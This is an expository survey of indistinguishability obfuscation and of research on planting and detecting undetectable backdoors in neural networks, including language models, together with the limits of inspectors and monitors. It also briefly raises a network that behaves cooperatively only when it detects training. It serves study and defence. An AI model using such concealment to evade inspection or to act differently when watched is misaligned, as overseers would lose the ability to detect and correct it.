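A bilinear map is a multilinear map that supports only one multiplication of hidden numbers. Cryptographers trust bilinear maps much more than multilinear maps of higher degree, so they tried to build iO with as few multiplications as possible. They reduced the required degree to three, but the only candidate maps of degree three had the same weaknesses as before. Later proposals combined bilinear maps with new kinds of pseudorandom generators, but attackers broke some of those generators too.

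### The assumptions behind the 2020 construction

Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, proved that iO for all polynomial-size circuits exists if four problems are hard. Cryptographers had studied all four for other purposes:

- **Learning with errors (LWE).** This is the assumption behind compute-and-compare obfuscation, in which every equation has a small random error.
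- **Learning parity with noise (LPN) over large fields.** Most of the equations are exactly right, but a few, in unknown positions, have completely random errors.
- **A pseudorandom generator with constant locality.** The generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random, although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits.
- **A Diffie–Hellman-type assumption on bilinear groups.** Numbers hidden in the exponents of certain algebraic groups stay hidden, even though a user can add them freely and multiply two of them once.

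A calculation shows why the LPN assumption is plausible. Suppose there are 10,000 unknowns and about one equation in 100 is wrong. An attacker who knew 10,000 suitable correct equations could solve for the unknowns with school algebra. But the probability that 10,000 equations picked at random are all correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

The 2020 preprint uses a bilinear-group assumption called SXDH, and the version that Jain and colleagues published in 2021 uses the Decision Linear assumption instead. In one form of this assumption, the attacker sees hidden versions of x, y, xr and ys for random x, y, r and s, and must distinguish a hidden r + s from a hidden random number. In later work, the same three researchers dropped LWE and relied only on LPN, the generator and the Decision Linear assumption. In their 2022 survey, they call the complete construction "quite complex" and leave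 open whether anyone can make iO efficient enough to implement.

### From functional encryption to iO

The construction first builds functional encryption and then converts it into iO. In ordinary encryption, whoever has the key can read the whole message. A functional encryption key instead lets its holder compute a particular function f of an encrypted message m, but learn nothing about m beyond f(m). For example, a mail server could hold a key that reveals only whether an encrypted email is spam. A functional encryption scheme is compact if the work of encrypting a message grows more slowly than the size of the function that the key computes, if at all.

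*Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Compact Functional Encryption* (Ananth and Jain, 2015) and *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Functional Encryption* (Bitansky and Vaikuntanathan, 2015) proved that compact functional encryption is enough to build iO if it is secure in a strong sense. The construction can be pictured as a binary tree. The obfuscated program consists of an encryption of the circuit C, at the root, and a functional key for each level. Applying a level's key to an encryption of C and the input bits so far produces two new encryptions, one with 0 added as the next bit and one with 1. To run the program on a 64-bit input x, the user follows the matching branch 64 times and then applies a final key that reveals only C(x). The full tree has 2⁶⁴ leaves, but the user computes only one path through it.

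Compactness keeps the root small. Each key computes a function that outputs two encryptions. If an encryption had to be as long as the output of the function applied to it, each encryption would be at least twice as long as those one level below, and the root would be at least 2⁶⁴ times as long as a leaf.

The construction can start from an obfuscator whose output is only slightly shorter than the truth table. As Jain and colleagues explain, the obfuscated circuit may have length 2ⁿ⁽¹⁻ᵉ⁾ times a polynomial in the size of the original, for some fixed e above zero. For 64-bit inputs and e = 0.1, ignoring the polynomial, this is about 84 times shorter than the truth table but still far too long to be practical. Repeating the compression reduces the length to a polynomial.

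The assumptions provide this initial saving. The construction replaces each row of the truth table with a randomised encoding, which reveals C(x) but nothing more about C. A very simple circuit can compute each encoding. Every row needs its own random bits, and storing them all would use up the saving, so the pseudorandom generator produces them from a shorter seed. The obfuscated program must keep this seed secret but still let the user compute the encodings from it. Bilinear maps can do this only for polynomials of degree two, and the generator needs a higher degree.

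The construction uses LPN to keep the arithmetic on hidden values at degree two. It publishes the seed with LPN noise added, so the user can do the higher-degree part of the calculation on public numbers. The result is wrong only in the few places the noise affects. A short hidden correction fixes these errors and takes only degree-two arithmetic to apply.

### Why the proof goes through every input

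To prove that a reader cannot tell the obfuscated C₀ from the obfuscated C₁, cryptographers define a series of programs. The program Hᵢ uses C₁ for the first i inputs and C₀ for the rest, so H₀ is C₀ and the last program is C₁. Neighbouring programs use different circuits on only one input, and both circuits give the same output on that input. The security of functional encryption implies that a reader has at most some small advantage δ in telling neighbours apart. There are 2ⁿ steps for n-bit inputs, so the reader's total advantage could be as large as 2ⁿδ.

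For 64-bit inputs, a δ of one in a billion would therefore be useless. The proof needs subexponential hardness, which means that an efficient attacker's advantage is at most 2 to the power −λᶜ for some constant c above zero. If c is 1/2, a λ of 4,096 only cancels out the 2⁶⁴ steps, and bringing the total advantage down to 2⁻⁴⁰ takes a λ of 10,816. In *Fully Secure Functional Encryption without Obfuscation*, Garg, Gentry and colleagues describe the alternative available in 2016, a separate assumption for practically every circuit.

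An informal argument in Jain and Jin's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Mathematical Proofs of Equivalence* suggests why this cost is hard to avoid. A security proof normally gives a method for turning any reader who can tell two obfuscated programs apart into an algorithm for a hard problem such as LWE. Suppose two programs agree on every input except x*. A reader who knows x* can tell their obfuscations apart by running them on it. If the method also worked with this reader, it would solve LWE without a real attacker. The method must therefore detect that the two programs are not equivalent, and the obvious way is to try every input.

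### Proofs of equivalence

An inspector who compares a suspect circuit with a trusted one has the same difficulty, because deciding whether two circuits give the same output on every input is coNP-complete. But people often have a reason to believe two programs are equivalent, and they can sometimes write that reason as a short proof. Jain and Jin showed how to use such a proof in a security argument.

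They start with C₁ and turn it into C₂ by small changes that never affect the output:

1. Add the gates of C₂ one at a time beside C₁, without connecting them to the output.
2. Add the proof line by line, treating each line as a small circuit, and combine its value with the output through an AND gate. Every line of a valid proof is always true, so the output stays the same.
3. The last line of the proof states that C₁ and C₂ have equal outputs. With that line in place, switch the output from C₁ to C₂.
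4. Remove the lines of the proof in reverse order, and then the gates of C₁.

Each line of the proof follows from a fixed number of earlier lines, so each change involves only a small group of gates. The group's size grows with the logarithm of the proof's length when the AND gates are arranged as a tree. Anyone can check a change that small by trying all the values on the wires involved. Jain and Jin's security argument goes through these changes instead of the inputs, so the loss no longer depends on the input length. Their obfuscator still uses LWE, strong one-way functions and an existing obfuscator for small circuits.

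The method works only when there is a short proof that the two programs are equivalent. If NP and coNP differ, as most complexity theorists believe, some pairs of equivalent circuits have no short proof of equivalence in propositional logic. For programs with inputs of unlimited length, Jain and Jin use proofs in a system called PV, which formalises polynomial-time reasoning. PV can prove that several standard encryption schemes decrypt correctly, but it probably cannot prove Fermat's little theorem, a basic fact about prime numbers, because a proof would yield a fast factoring algorithm.

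If a maker supplies a short proof that the delivered circuit is equivalent to a trusted one, an inspector can quickly check it line by line and rule out any hidden difference. A maker who has added a hidden function cannot supply such a proof, because the two circuits are not equivalent.

### Hidden functions with few triggers

A program with a hidden function is not equivalent to its clean counterpart, because their outputs differ on the trigger. The definition of iO therefore does not directly guarantee that an inspector will be unable to tell them apart. Anyone who finds the trigger can distinguish them by running both programs on it. The important question is whether someone who cannot find the trigger could still notice a difference in the code.

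Boyle, Chung and Pass proved in *On Extractability Obfuscation* that every indistinguishability obfuscator prevents this when the triggers are few. Suppose C₀ and C₁ differ on at most polynomially many inputs, and an efficient reader can tell their obfuscations apart with a noticeable advantage. Then an efficient algorithm, given the original code of C₀ and C₁, can find an input on which they differ. So if finding such an input is infeasible, so is telling the obfuscated programs apart.

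If the circuits differ only on an unknown input x*, the proof finds x* by binary search, using a reader who can tell C₀ from C₁ after obfuscation. A third circuit behaves like C₀ on the lower half of the possible inputs and like C₁ on the upper half. It is equivalent to C₀ if x* is in the lower half, and to C₁ otherwise. iO makes equivalent circuits indistinguishable, so the reader can tell the third circuit from only one of the other two. Testing the reader on a number of samples shows which one, and therefore which half contains x*. For a 64-bit input, 64 rounds are enough to find x*.

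With several differing inputs, the reader's advantage may split between the two halves. The differing inputs split too, so in at least one half the advantage per differing input stays about the same. Boyle and colleagues follow every half in which the advantage stays above a threshold. This argument fails when the number of differing inputs exceeds every polynomial, because each might contribute a negligible amount to the reader's advantage.

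The theorem requires the trigger to be hard to find even for someone who has the unobfuscated code, so it does not apply directly to a program with a readable comparison such as "if x == 7310582946120385517". The result on best possible obfuscation extends it to such programs. If some equivalent program of the same length hides the trigger, the obfuscated form of the readable program hides it too. Wee's password check is one such equivalent, provided that Wee's assumption holds and the trigger is chosen at random.

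### Triggers that match many inputs

Some triggers are properties shared by a huge number of inputs, such as a valid digital signature from the program's maker. Differing-inputs obfuscation, a stronger notion that Barak and colleagues had proposed, would cover these cases. It requires that if no efficient algorithm can find an input on which two programs differ, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart, no matter how many inputs the programs differ on.

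In *On the Implausibility of Differing-Inputs Obfuscation and Extractable Witness Encryption*, Garg, Gentry and colleagues give reasons to doubt that any obfuscator can guarantee this for all programs when the reader has extra information. In their example, one program always outputs 0, and the other outputs 1 when the input is a message with a valid signature and 0 otherwise. Finding an input on which they differ therefore requires forging a signature. The extra information is an obfuscated helper program that contains the signing key. The helper accepts any circuit, signs a short digest of the circuit's text, runs the circuit on the digest and its signature, and outputs the resulting bit. A reader can give the helper either obfuscated program and tell from the output which one it is, without ever seeing a signature.

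The example works only if obfuscation protects the signatures inside the helper. Garg and colleagues conjecture that it can but have not proved it, so their result does not rule out differing-inputs obfuscation. They also accept that relying on differing-inputs obfuscation may be reasonable for particular programs. An inspector is unlikely to have such a helper, because only someone with the maker's signing key could produce it.

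### Lockable obfuscation

For one broad class of triggers, cryptographers can avoid this uncertainty. In *Lockable Obfuscation*, Goyal, Koppula and Waters developed essentially the same tool as Wichs and Zirdelis's compute-and-compare obfuscation, independently and at the same time. The obfuscated program releases a secret message only when the output of a program P matches a target value α, called the lock. It has a negligible chance of error, and P's output may match the lock on one input or a vast number of them.

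The security condition is that if α is random and secret, the obfuscated program looks like the output of a simulator given only the lengths of P and the message. An inspector therefore cannot tell whether the program ever accepts anything. For example, suppose P₁ outputs its own input, so its obfuscated form accepts when x = α, and P₂ is equally long but outputs zeros on every input. If the lock α is a random 128-bit string, the chance that P₂'s output matches it is one in 2¹²⁸. Both obfuscated programs look like the simulator's output, so they look like each other, although one has an accepting input and the other almost certainly has none.

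The proof relies on the secrecy of the lock and does not go through the inputs one at a time, so Goyal and colleagues need to assume only the ordinary polynomial hardness of LWE. Wichs and Zirdelis explain that the construction uses a multilinear map that attackers had broken in other applications, but uses it in a restricted way that is provably secure under LWE.

### What an efficient inspector cannot do

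Lockable obfuscation leaves one clue, which is that an inspector can see that a program contains a locked component and reject it for that reason. Applying iO to the whole program removes this clue. The argument involves three programs of equal length. N is a clean program, padded if necessary. A behaves like N but also has a hidden function behind a lock. B is like A, except that its lock can never open.

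The security of lockable obfuscation means that no efficient reader can tell A from B. Obfuscating both again with iO doesn't help the reader, who could have done that unaided. B gives the same output as N on every input, apart from the negligible chance of error, so no efficient reader can tell B from N once both are obfuscated with iO. Therefore no efficient reader can tell the obfuscated A from the obfuscated N, even though A has a hidden function and N has none.

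If an efficient inspection method clears the obfuscated N 99 per cent of the time, it also clears the obfuscated A 99 per cent of the time, up to a negligible difference. So when makers can choose the form of their programs, no efficient method that sees only the delivered code can clear every harmless program and stop every harmful one. This limit depends on LWE and the assumptions behind iO, and it requires a lock value that the inspector cannot predict.

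The result concerns programs that someone has deliberately obfuscated in this way, and it does not make ordinary code harder to inspect. An inspector can refuse all obfuscated programs, but that stops N as well as A, and N's maker may only have wanted to protect a trade secret. N's maker can satisfy the inspector by handing over the original source code and the random choices that the obfuscator made. Because the obfuscator is a public algorithm, the inspector can rerun it with those inputs, confirm that the result matches the delivered program exactly, and review the readable source instead.

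## The view that trained weights can hide a function from a reader who sees them all

The maker of an obfuscated program can satisfy an inspector by handing over the readable source. A neural network has no such source, because its weights come from training. The closest substitute is a full record of the data, software and random numbers used in training. An inspector could rerun the training from this record and confirm that it produces the delivered weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that for some simple networks, even when the rerun matches, the inspector cannot tell whether the trainer has kept a secret way to control the network.

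Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a network that approves or refuses loans. The bank tries the network on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company may know how to change any application very slightly so that the network approves it, and could sell this service to applicants. Machine-learning researchers call such a hidden function a backdoor, and the secret needed to use it is the key.

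### A guessing game

Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability by comparing honest training, which is the procedure the client asked for, with altered training, which produces a network together with a key. In the test, a referee tosses a fair coin, runs honest training if it lands heads and altered training if it lands tails, and gives the resulting network to an inspector. The inspector may know both procedures in full, but not the key, and has to say which procedure produced the network. Someone who guesses without looking at the network is right half the time.

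An alteration to a network is computationally undetectable if no efficient inspector can guess whether a network has been altered with a probability of success more than negligibly above one half. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for inspectors who can only run the network, and white-box undetectable if it also holds for inspectors who have the architecture and every weight.

Statistical undetectability applies even to inspectors with unlimited computing time. Such an inspector can only exploit differences in how often the two procedures produce each possible network. The total variation distance measures these differences. It is half the sum, over all possible networks, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities. If the distance is d, the best possible inspector is right with probability 1/2 + d/2.

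Suppose that training can produce only two networks, A and B. Honest training produces each of them half the time, while altered training produces A 51 per cent of the time and B 49 per cent. The distance between the two distributions is (0.01 + 0.01)/2 = 0.01. However fast the inspector's computer is, the best strategy is to answer "altered" for A and "honest" for B. This is right 51 per cent of the time when the network is altered and 50 per cent when it is honest, or 50.5 per cent overall. In 1,000 rounds, the inspector can expect five more correct answers than someone who guesses at random.

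With a distance of 0.01, some altered networks can be much easier to recognise than others. For example, one in 100 could be obviously different while the other 99 were exactly like honest ones. An inspector who receives ten networks trained independently by the same procedure may do better than one who receives a single network. The distance between altered and honest batches of ten is at most ten times as large, so the best possible success rate rises to at most 55 per cent.

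A margin of 0.01 is large by cryptographers' standards. So although a statistical guarantee holds against more powerful inspectors than a computational one does, it may leave them a small chance of success that a computational guarantee would not.

### Three limits on inspectors

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if one-way functions exist, an efficient inspector with only black-box access cannot tell whether a trainer has altered a classifier, whatever model the classifier uses. They also proved that for two kinds of network with one hidden layer, an efficient inspector cannot tell even with all the weights and the training data. One proof assumes that certain problems of finding short vectors in a lattice, a many-dimensional grid of points, are hard. The other assumes that it is hard to detect a group of mutually connected points planted in a random graph, a task called the planted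 clique problem.

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extended white-box undetectability to much broader classes of network, including deep ones, provided that honest trainers also obfuscate their networks. They assume that one-way functions and iO exist.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved that backdoors can be statistically undetectable in a class of deep networks whose first layer is random and fixed. Their proof of undetectability needs no hardness assumption. They assume that lattice problems are hard only to show that people without the backdoor key cannot do what its owner can.

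The black-box theorem gives a trainer little protection from someone who can read the network's weights. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, point out that the mechanism behind the theorem remains visible there. An inspector can therefore see the mechanism and reject the network. But, as with an obfuscated password check, an efficient inspector without the key cannot find an input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree.

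### Why honest training has to be random

If honest training always turned the same data into the same weights, an inspector could detect an altered network by rerunning the training and comparing the result with the delivered network. The formal definition requires honest training to be efficient, so an efficient inspector could do this. An altered network can therefore escape detection only if it is hard to tell apart from the many different networks that honest training might have produced. To prove that it is, a mathematician needs to know how likely honest training is to produce each of those networks.

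For the one-hidden-layer networks, part of this distribution is known exactly, because the honest trainer draws the first-layer weights from a normal distribution (the bell curve) and trains only the output layer. A dishonest trainer can run the prescribed software on the prescribed data and tamper only with the source of random numbers. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* compares this to rolling a loaded die. Enough rolls would expose an ordinary loaded die, but cryptographers can design biased distributions that no known efficient test can distinguish from the fair one.

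The full training record therefore does not rule out a hidden function. The inspector can check that the software used the recorded numbers, but not that those numbers came from a fair source, unless the inspector supplied them or otherwise controlled how they were drawn.

The margin also differs between the two kinds of network. It is negligible under the lattice assumption. Under the planted clique assumption, it shrinks towards zero as the network grows, but Eggen and colleagues note that it is not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

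### Honest networks that are already obfuscated

Goldwasser and colleagues considered using indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) to extend their white-box result but judged its guarantee too weak. iO doesn't make an obfuscated program look like an ordinary one, so a reader could potentially tell a network that contains an obfuscated circuit from one that doesn't.

Kalavasis and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the definition of honest training. In their setting, an honest trainer may train a network by any method, but then converts it into a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network that gives approximately the same outputs. Every honest network therefore contains an obfuscated circuit, so an altered network no longer stands out by having one. They justify the extra step on the grounds that trainers want to protect trade secrets and private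 training data, which someone might otherwise recover from the weights.

The theorem does not apply to an inspector who accepts only networks exactly as training produced them. Such an inspector would also reject networks obfuscated for legitimate reasons, but such obfuscation is still hypothetical for neural networks. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical".

The altered network can contain any second function, which takes over when the input carries the key. In the version for language models, the hidden function can be a complete second model that behaves differently. That version also assumes a steganographic function, a method for hiding a message in ordinary text and recovering it. Kalavasis and colleagues give a simple illustration of such a function but leave building one outside the scope of their paper.

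### Control over inputs, not a plan of action

The white-box results of 2022 and 2026 give the owner of the key a more limited power to create adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model go wrong. In the 2022 results, the owner can reverse a yes-or-no classification by changing the input slightly. In the 2026 result, the owner can take any input and find a very different one that produces almost the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that someone could use such pairs to cause false alarms or missed detections in a sensitive system.

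In both cases, somebody has to submit a specially prepared input each time. These theorems do not show that weights can conceal a long sequence of actions that begins on a certain date or after a certain event. Someone inspecting a loan classifier might worry most about prepared inputs, but a concealed plan may matter more in a system that acts by itself over long periods. Of the three papers, only the one by Kalavasis and colleagues covers concealed plans.

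Using a key from the 2022 white-box results also risks giving others the same ability. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that an observer who sees one prepared input next to its original can then prepare others. Their black-box version does not have this weakness.

Even this limited power matters to anyone who certifies that networks resist adversarial examples. Suppose a training method always produced perfectly resistant networks, and a trainer could undetectably alter the method to plant a backdoor. Every input to an altered network would then have an adversarial example nearby, yet an efficient inspector who certified the resistant networks would certify the altered ones almost as often. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that undetectable backdoors are a serious obstacle to certifying resistance, even for training methods not yet invented.

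### The frozen first layer

The 2026 theorem applies to deep networks, but they have to meet three conditions:

- **A random first layer.** The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of independent, normally distributed random numbers, which training never changes. It reduces n input values to a much smaller number m.
- **Well-behaved later layers.** Training can adjust these layers freely as long as they neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
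- **Whole-number inputs.** The inputs come from a limited range, such as pixel brightnesses from 0 to 255.

Random compression is an established technique because it roughly preserves the distances between data points. The condition on later layers is more restrictive. It excludes the common function that replaces negative sums with zero, since that function gives the same output for many inputs, and it excludes any later layer that reduces the number of values. Bogdanov and colleagues need this condition to ensure that any exploitable pair of inputs comes from the first layer, where they can prove that outsiders will not find it.

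The total variation distance is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. By this formula, a distance of 0.01 requires n to be 10,000 times m. For example, the first layer would have to reduce an image with a million pixel values to 100 numbers.

Bogdanov and colleagues also trained a small demonstration network on pictures of clothing. A simple classifier using the network's output labelled about 89 per cent of test pictures correctly, compared with at most 84 per cent for purely linear models, so the three conditions still allow useful learning. But the first layer reduced 784 pixel values only as far as 256 numbers. The formula gives a distance of 0.57 for these sizes, which means an inspector could be right up to 79 per cent of the time. The true figure depends on the factors that the formula omits, and Bogdanov and colleagues leave calculating it to future work.

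They also prove that the distance cannot be much smaller than the formula suggests. A quick test that adds up the squares of the first-layer weights achieves an advantage of order √(m/n), and a test with unlimited computing power can improve on that advantage by at most a logarithmic factor.

### Whether the key is worth having

Bogdanov and colleagues object that the key in the 2022 construction based on lattice problems gives the trainer no real advantage, a point they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Goldwasser and colleagues had proved that inspectors could not detect the alteration, but they had not proved that outsiders needed the key to produce equally strong adversarial examples. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, an efficient outsider can produce stronger ones without the key.

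Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that their changes to the input were far smaller than those behind naturally occurring adversarial examples. But a capable attacker may find better adversarial examples than the ones that occur naturally. This objection does not affect their proof of undetectability. It also does not affect their black-box result, because an outsider in that setting provably cannot find any input on which the altered model differs from the original.

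Bogdanov and colleagues answer the objection by measuring how much a key helps. Suppose that nobody without the key can efficiently find two different inputs whose outputs are less than 0.1 apart, while the key's owner can always find two whose outputs are within 0.001 of each other. The strength of the backdoor is the ratio of these distances, which is 100 here. If the ratio is below 1, the key is useless. They prove that the strength of their own construction grows exponentially with n/m, provided that lattice problems are hard.

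This is a good answer for the new construction but not for the old one, because the two concern different kinds of adversarial example. The guarantee also needs heavy compression, and in the demonstration network n/m is only about 3. The main term in the formula, 2^(n/m), is then about 8, which the formula divides by √(nm), or 448. So the theorem does not guarantee that the key has any value at this size.

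In separate trials, Bogdanov and colleagues used a single layer of 100 inputs, and the key had a strength of about a billion against the algorithms they tried. They say the statistical guarantee does not cover such extreme settings. They find it plausible that no efficient inspector could detect the alteration there, but have not proved it.

### Sabotage without a difference in the weights

If honest and altered networks come from almost the same distribution, any property that nearly all altered networks have must also be common among honest ones. Bogdanov and colleagues conclude that every network that meets their conditions, honest or altered, contains exploitable pairs of inputs, and that no efficient algorithm can find these pairs from the weights. An honest trainer does not know the pairs either, but a dishonest trainer does because of how they generated the first layer.

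A similar example is the number 8,633, which is 89 times 97. Someone who got it by multiplying the two primes knows its factors, while someone who picked it from a list has to search for them. A third person cannot tell from the number which of the two supplied it.

The sabotage in these networks thus lies in what the trainer knows, not in the weights. An inspector with unlimited time could list every exploitable pair and still have almost no evidence about whether the trainer knew any of them. Even honestly trained networks are not safe, because a breakthrough on lattice problems might let someone exploit them too. An inspector worried about these pairs therefore has more reason to reject all networks of this type than to search for dishonest trainers.

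The same reasoning limits what a trainer can hide statistically. Suppose honest training never produces a network with a certain kind of misbehaviour. An inspector with unlimited time could test for it by running a network on every possible input. If the total variation distance between the distributions of honest and altered networks is 0.01, at most one altered network in 100 can misbehave this way, since otherwise the test would separate the two groups too well. A trainer who wants to reliably add behaviour that honest networks lack can therefore hope only for computational undetectability, which depends on hardness assumptions.

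### What remains unproved for ordinary large networks

Ordinary training adjusts every layer many times. The distribution of the random starting weights is known, but the distribution of the finished weights depends on the data and the course of training. Eggen and colleagues write that a proof for modern networks would probably require a mathematical description of trained weights, and that finding one "remains an open problem". Training may also erase any pattern a dishonest trainer puts in the initial weights. Aleksander Mądry, a machine-learning researcher at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that many-layered networks are hard to reason about because the effects cascade from one layer to the next.

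In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) study image classifiers that are already trained. They acknowledge that there is no standard distribution of clean weights for these classifiers, so they define one by adding random noise of a known strength to the clean weights. Under an assumption related to the planted clique problem, they prove that no efficient inspector can tell an altered classifier from a clean one with this noise added.

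They argue that this comparison is the right one because the noisy classifiers give the same labels as the original, so a sound detector should accept them. Eggen and colleagues reply that training does not naturally produce weights with added noise. This reply matters most for a cautious inspector, who does not have to accept every harmless network. If the inspector rejects weights that seem to contain added noise, the theorem no longer shows that the altered classifier would pass inspection.

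For trained image classifiers, Eggen and colleagues only conjecture that practical tests cannot distinguish altered weights from unaltered ones, because normal training also leaves strong patterns that could look like tampering. The conjecture assumes that the inspector has no clean network for comparison and cannot train one.

The proof by Kalavasis and colleagues is the only one of these that applies to large language models, and it holds only if honest developers also obfuscate their models. Nobody has proved either that the weights of an ordinarily trained language model can hide a function from every efficient reader or that some efficient reader could always find such a function.

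## The view that inspection works on the networks people actually train

The theorems about hidden functions concern a maker who deliberately chooses a form that is hard to read. Ordinary training does not reward a network for being unreadable, so optimists expect trained networks to resemble the industrial circuits that equivalence checkers routinely handle, rather than the worst cases that defeat every efficient algorithm. If they are right, an inspector with the weights can usually find a hidden function, even though no method works on every network.

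### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, put part of this view into mathematical form. They worked at the Alignment Research Center, a group that looks for formal explanations of how neural networks behave. Their paper describes a game between a maker and an inspector, who both know a class of functions that answer yes or no, such as all decision trees below a certain size:

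1. The maker chooses an honest function f from the class and a distribution D, which specifies how often each input occurs.
2. A referee draws a trigger x* at random from D.
3. The maker chooses an altered function f* from the class. It must disagree with f on x*, but the inputs on which the two disagree may make up at most a small share ε of those drawn from D.
4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the inspector either f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The inspector sees the function's full description and has to say which pair it is.

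A class is defendable if some inspection method wins almost every time, even against a maker who knows the method.

The inspector here has to decide only whether a given input is a trigger. This is easier than certifying a program, which requires deciding whether any possible input is a trigger. A monitor that checks each input as it reaches a running system has the same task as the inspector.

The random trigger also restricts the maker, who must choose f before seeing x*. Suppose the maker could instead choose f after seeing x*, from the class of functions that answer yes on exactly one input. The maker could pick an honest function that answers yes on x* and an altered one that answers yes on a different input. The altered function would look exactly like an honest one, so no inspector could do better than guess.

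### Learning as a defence

For an inspector with unlimited computing time, the best chance of winning depends on the class's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues proved that this chance is the larger of one half and 1 minus a constant multiple of dε.

In their method, the inspector runs the suspect function on about 1/(5ε) random inputs, uses the answers to predict the answer on the input in question, and compares the prediction with the function's actual output. A sample of this size has at most about a one in five chance of including an input on which the altered function f* differs from the honest function f. The prediction therefore usually reflects the honest function, and a mismatch suggests that the input is a trigger. The inspector repeats this with fresh samples and takes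 a majority vote. If d is 1,000 and the altered function differs on one input in a million, each sample contains about 200,000 inputs. With enough repetitions, the inspector wins at least about 98.5 per cent of the time.

The maker has the advantage when ε is larger than about 1/d. There are then d inputs on which every pattern of answers belongs to some function in the class. Changing the answer on one of them produces another normal function in the class, so the inspector cannot detect the change.

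The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time. But some classes are efficiently learnable, meaning a fast algorithm can, with high probability, approximate any function in the class to any desired accuracy from random examples. Christiano and colleagues proved that every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. If programs can consult a shared table of random values, some classes are efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

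This result supports the optimists less directly than it may seem to, because the theorem requires an algorithm that efficiently learns every function in the class. Finding one good network through training does not show that all networks of that size can be learned efficiently.

### Decision trees and circuits

An inspector can do better on decision trees by looking at how the tree reaches its answer. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely and the tree has polynomially many leaves, the inspector needs to run the tree only once, rejecting the input if it ends at an unusually deep leaf.

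For example, suppose that f and f* are trees with 1,000 leaves that differ on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 1/2ᵏ, so it ends at depth 30 or more with probability at most 1,000/2³⁰, which is less than one in a million. Any input that matches the trigger on every bit tested along the trigger's paths through f and f* also gets different answers from the two trees. If the two paths had fewer than 60 tests in total, more than one input in 2⁶⁰ would match. Since the path through f almost certainly has fewer than 30 tests, the path through f* must have more than 30.

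Christiano and colleagues call a defence of this kind mechanistic, because it uses the structure of the computation. Such defences can be fragile. For example, a defence that looks for gates receiving an unusual combination of inputs can miss a trigger in a logical formula. Thomas Read found a formula that differs from a much simpler one on a single input, although every gate in it receives every combination at least one time in eight when the formula's inputs are random. An equivalent formula does contain a part that almost never activates, so an inspector might have to rewrite the formula before looking for the trigger.

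If one-way functions and iO exist, no efficient inspector can win the game for general polynomial-size circuits noticeably more often than by guessing. This holds even though the inspector has the complete circuit and, in half the games, the trigger. In the proof, the honest circuit's answers look random to anyone without a secret key, so the inspector cannot work out what the right answer would have been. An inspector with the original key could easily spot the trigger. It is not known whether the result also holds for circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically.

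Christiano and colleagues think this construction is unlikely to arise from ordinary training. They think it much more plausible that a trained network could be informally obfuscated, since reverse-engineering networks is already difficult. They also worry about hidden functions that nobody planted. A network might learn to behave cooperatively only when its input contains signs of training. No referee picks this trigger at random, so the game's guarantees don't apply. A defence based on learning could also fail, because a similar learning process produced the behaviour.

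### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives a more general reason to expect that trained networks can be explained. It starts with the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would look for an explanation. A trained network makes far fewer errors on its training data than one with random weights, which would also be an outrageous coincidence if nothing in its structure explained it.

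The conjecture makes this precise for reversible circuits, whose gates never map two inputs to the same output. A circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, each would have a one in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros, and the probability that none did would be about one in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits, such as the one that flips every bit, have property P for an obvious reason.

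According to the conjecture, there is an efficient checker that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice, accepts every circuit with property P when given the right advice for that circuit, and rejects 99 per cent of random reversible circuits whatever the advice.

With 100 per cent instead of 99 per cent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. The 99 per cent version is much weaker. An earlier version concerned circuits that output 1 on every input, but it was too easy to satisfy, because a checker could ignore the advice and try a few random inputs.

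Obfuscation does not obviously refute the conjecture, because the conjecture requires only that suitable advice exists, not that anyone can find it efficiently. If someone obfuscates a circuit that has an explanation, the advice can consist of the original circuit, its explanation and the random choices the obfuscator made. The checker can then rerun the obfuscator and confirm that the output matches, as an inspector can when a maker hands over the source.

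An inspector without the maker's cooperation would still have to find the advice. The checker is also allowed to accept circuits that lack property P, as long as they are rare among random ones, and a hostile maker does not choose circuits at random. The checker could therefore wrongly accept a circuit that has the property except on one planted input. Even if the conjecture is true, then, it does not give inspectors a way to rule out a hidden function. The centre's researchers intend the conjecture as a test of their belief that networks have explanations, and say that a refutation might lead them to change direction.

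They have since adopted a more concrete goal, which the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. The underlying conjecture, as *Low probability estimation* summarises it, is that an algorithm using a network's structure can estimate any quantity at least as well as random sampling. Matching random sampling is not enough for rare triggers, because a sample of any practical size will almost certainly miss them.

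### Auditing games

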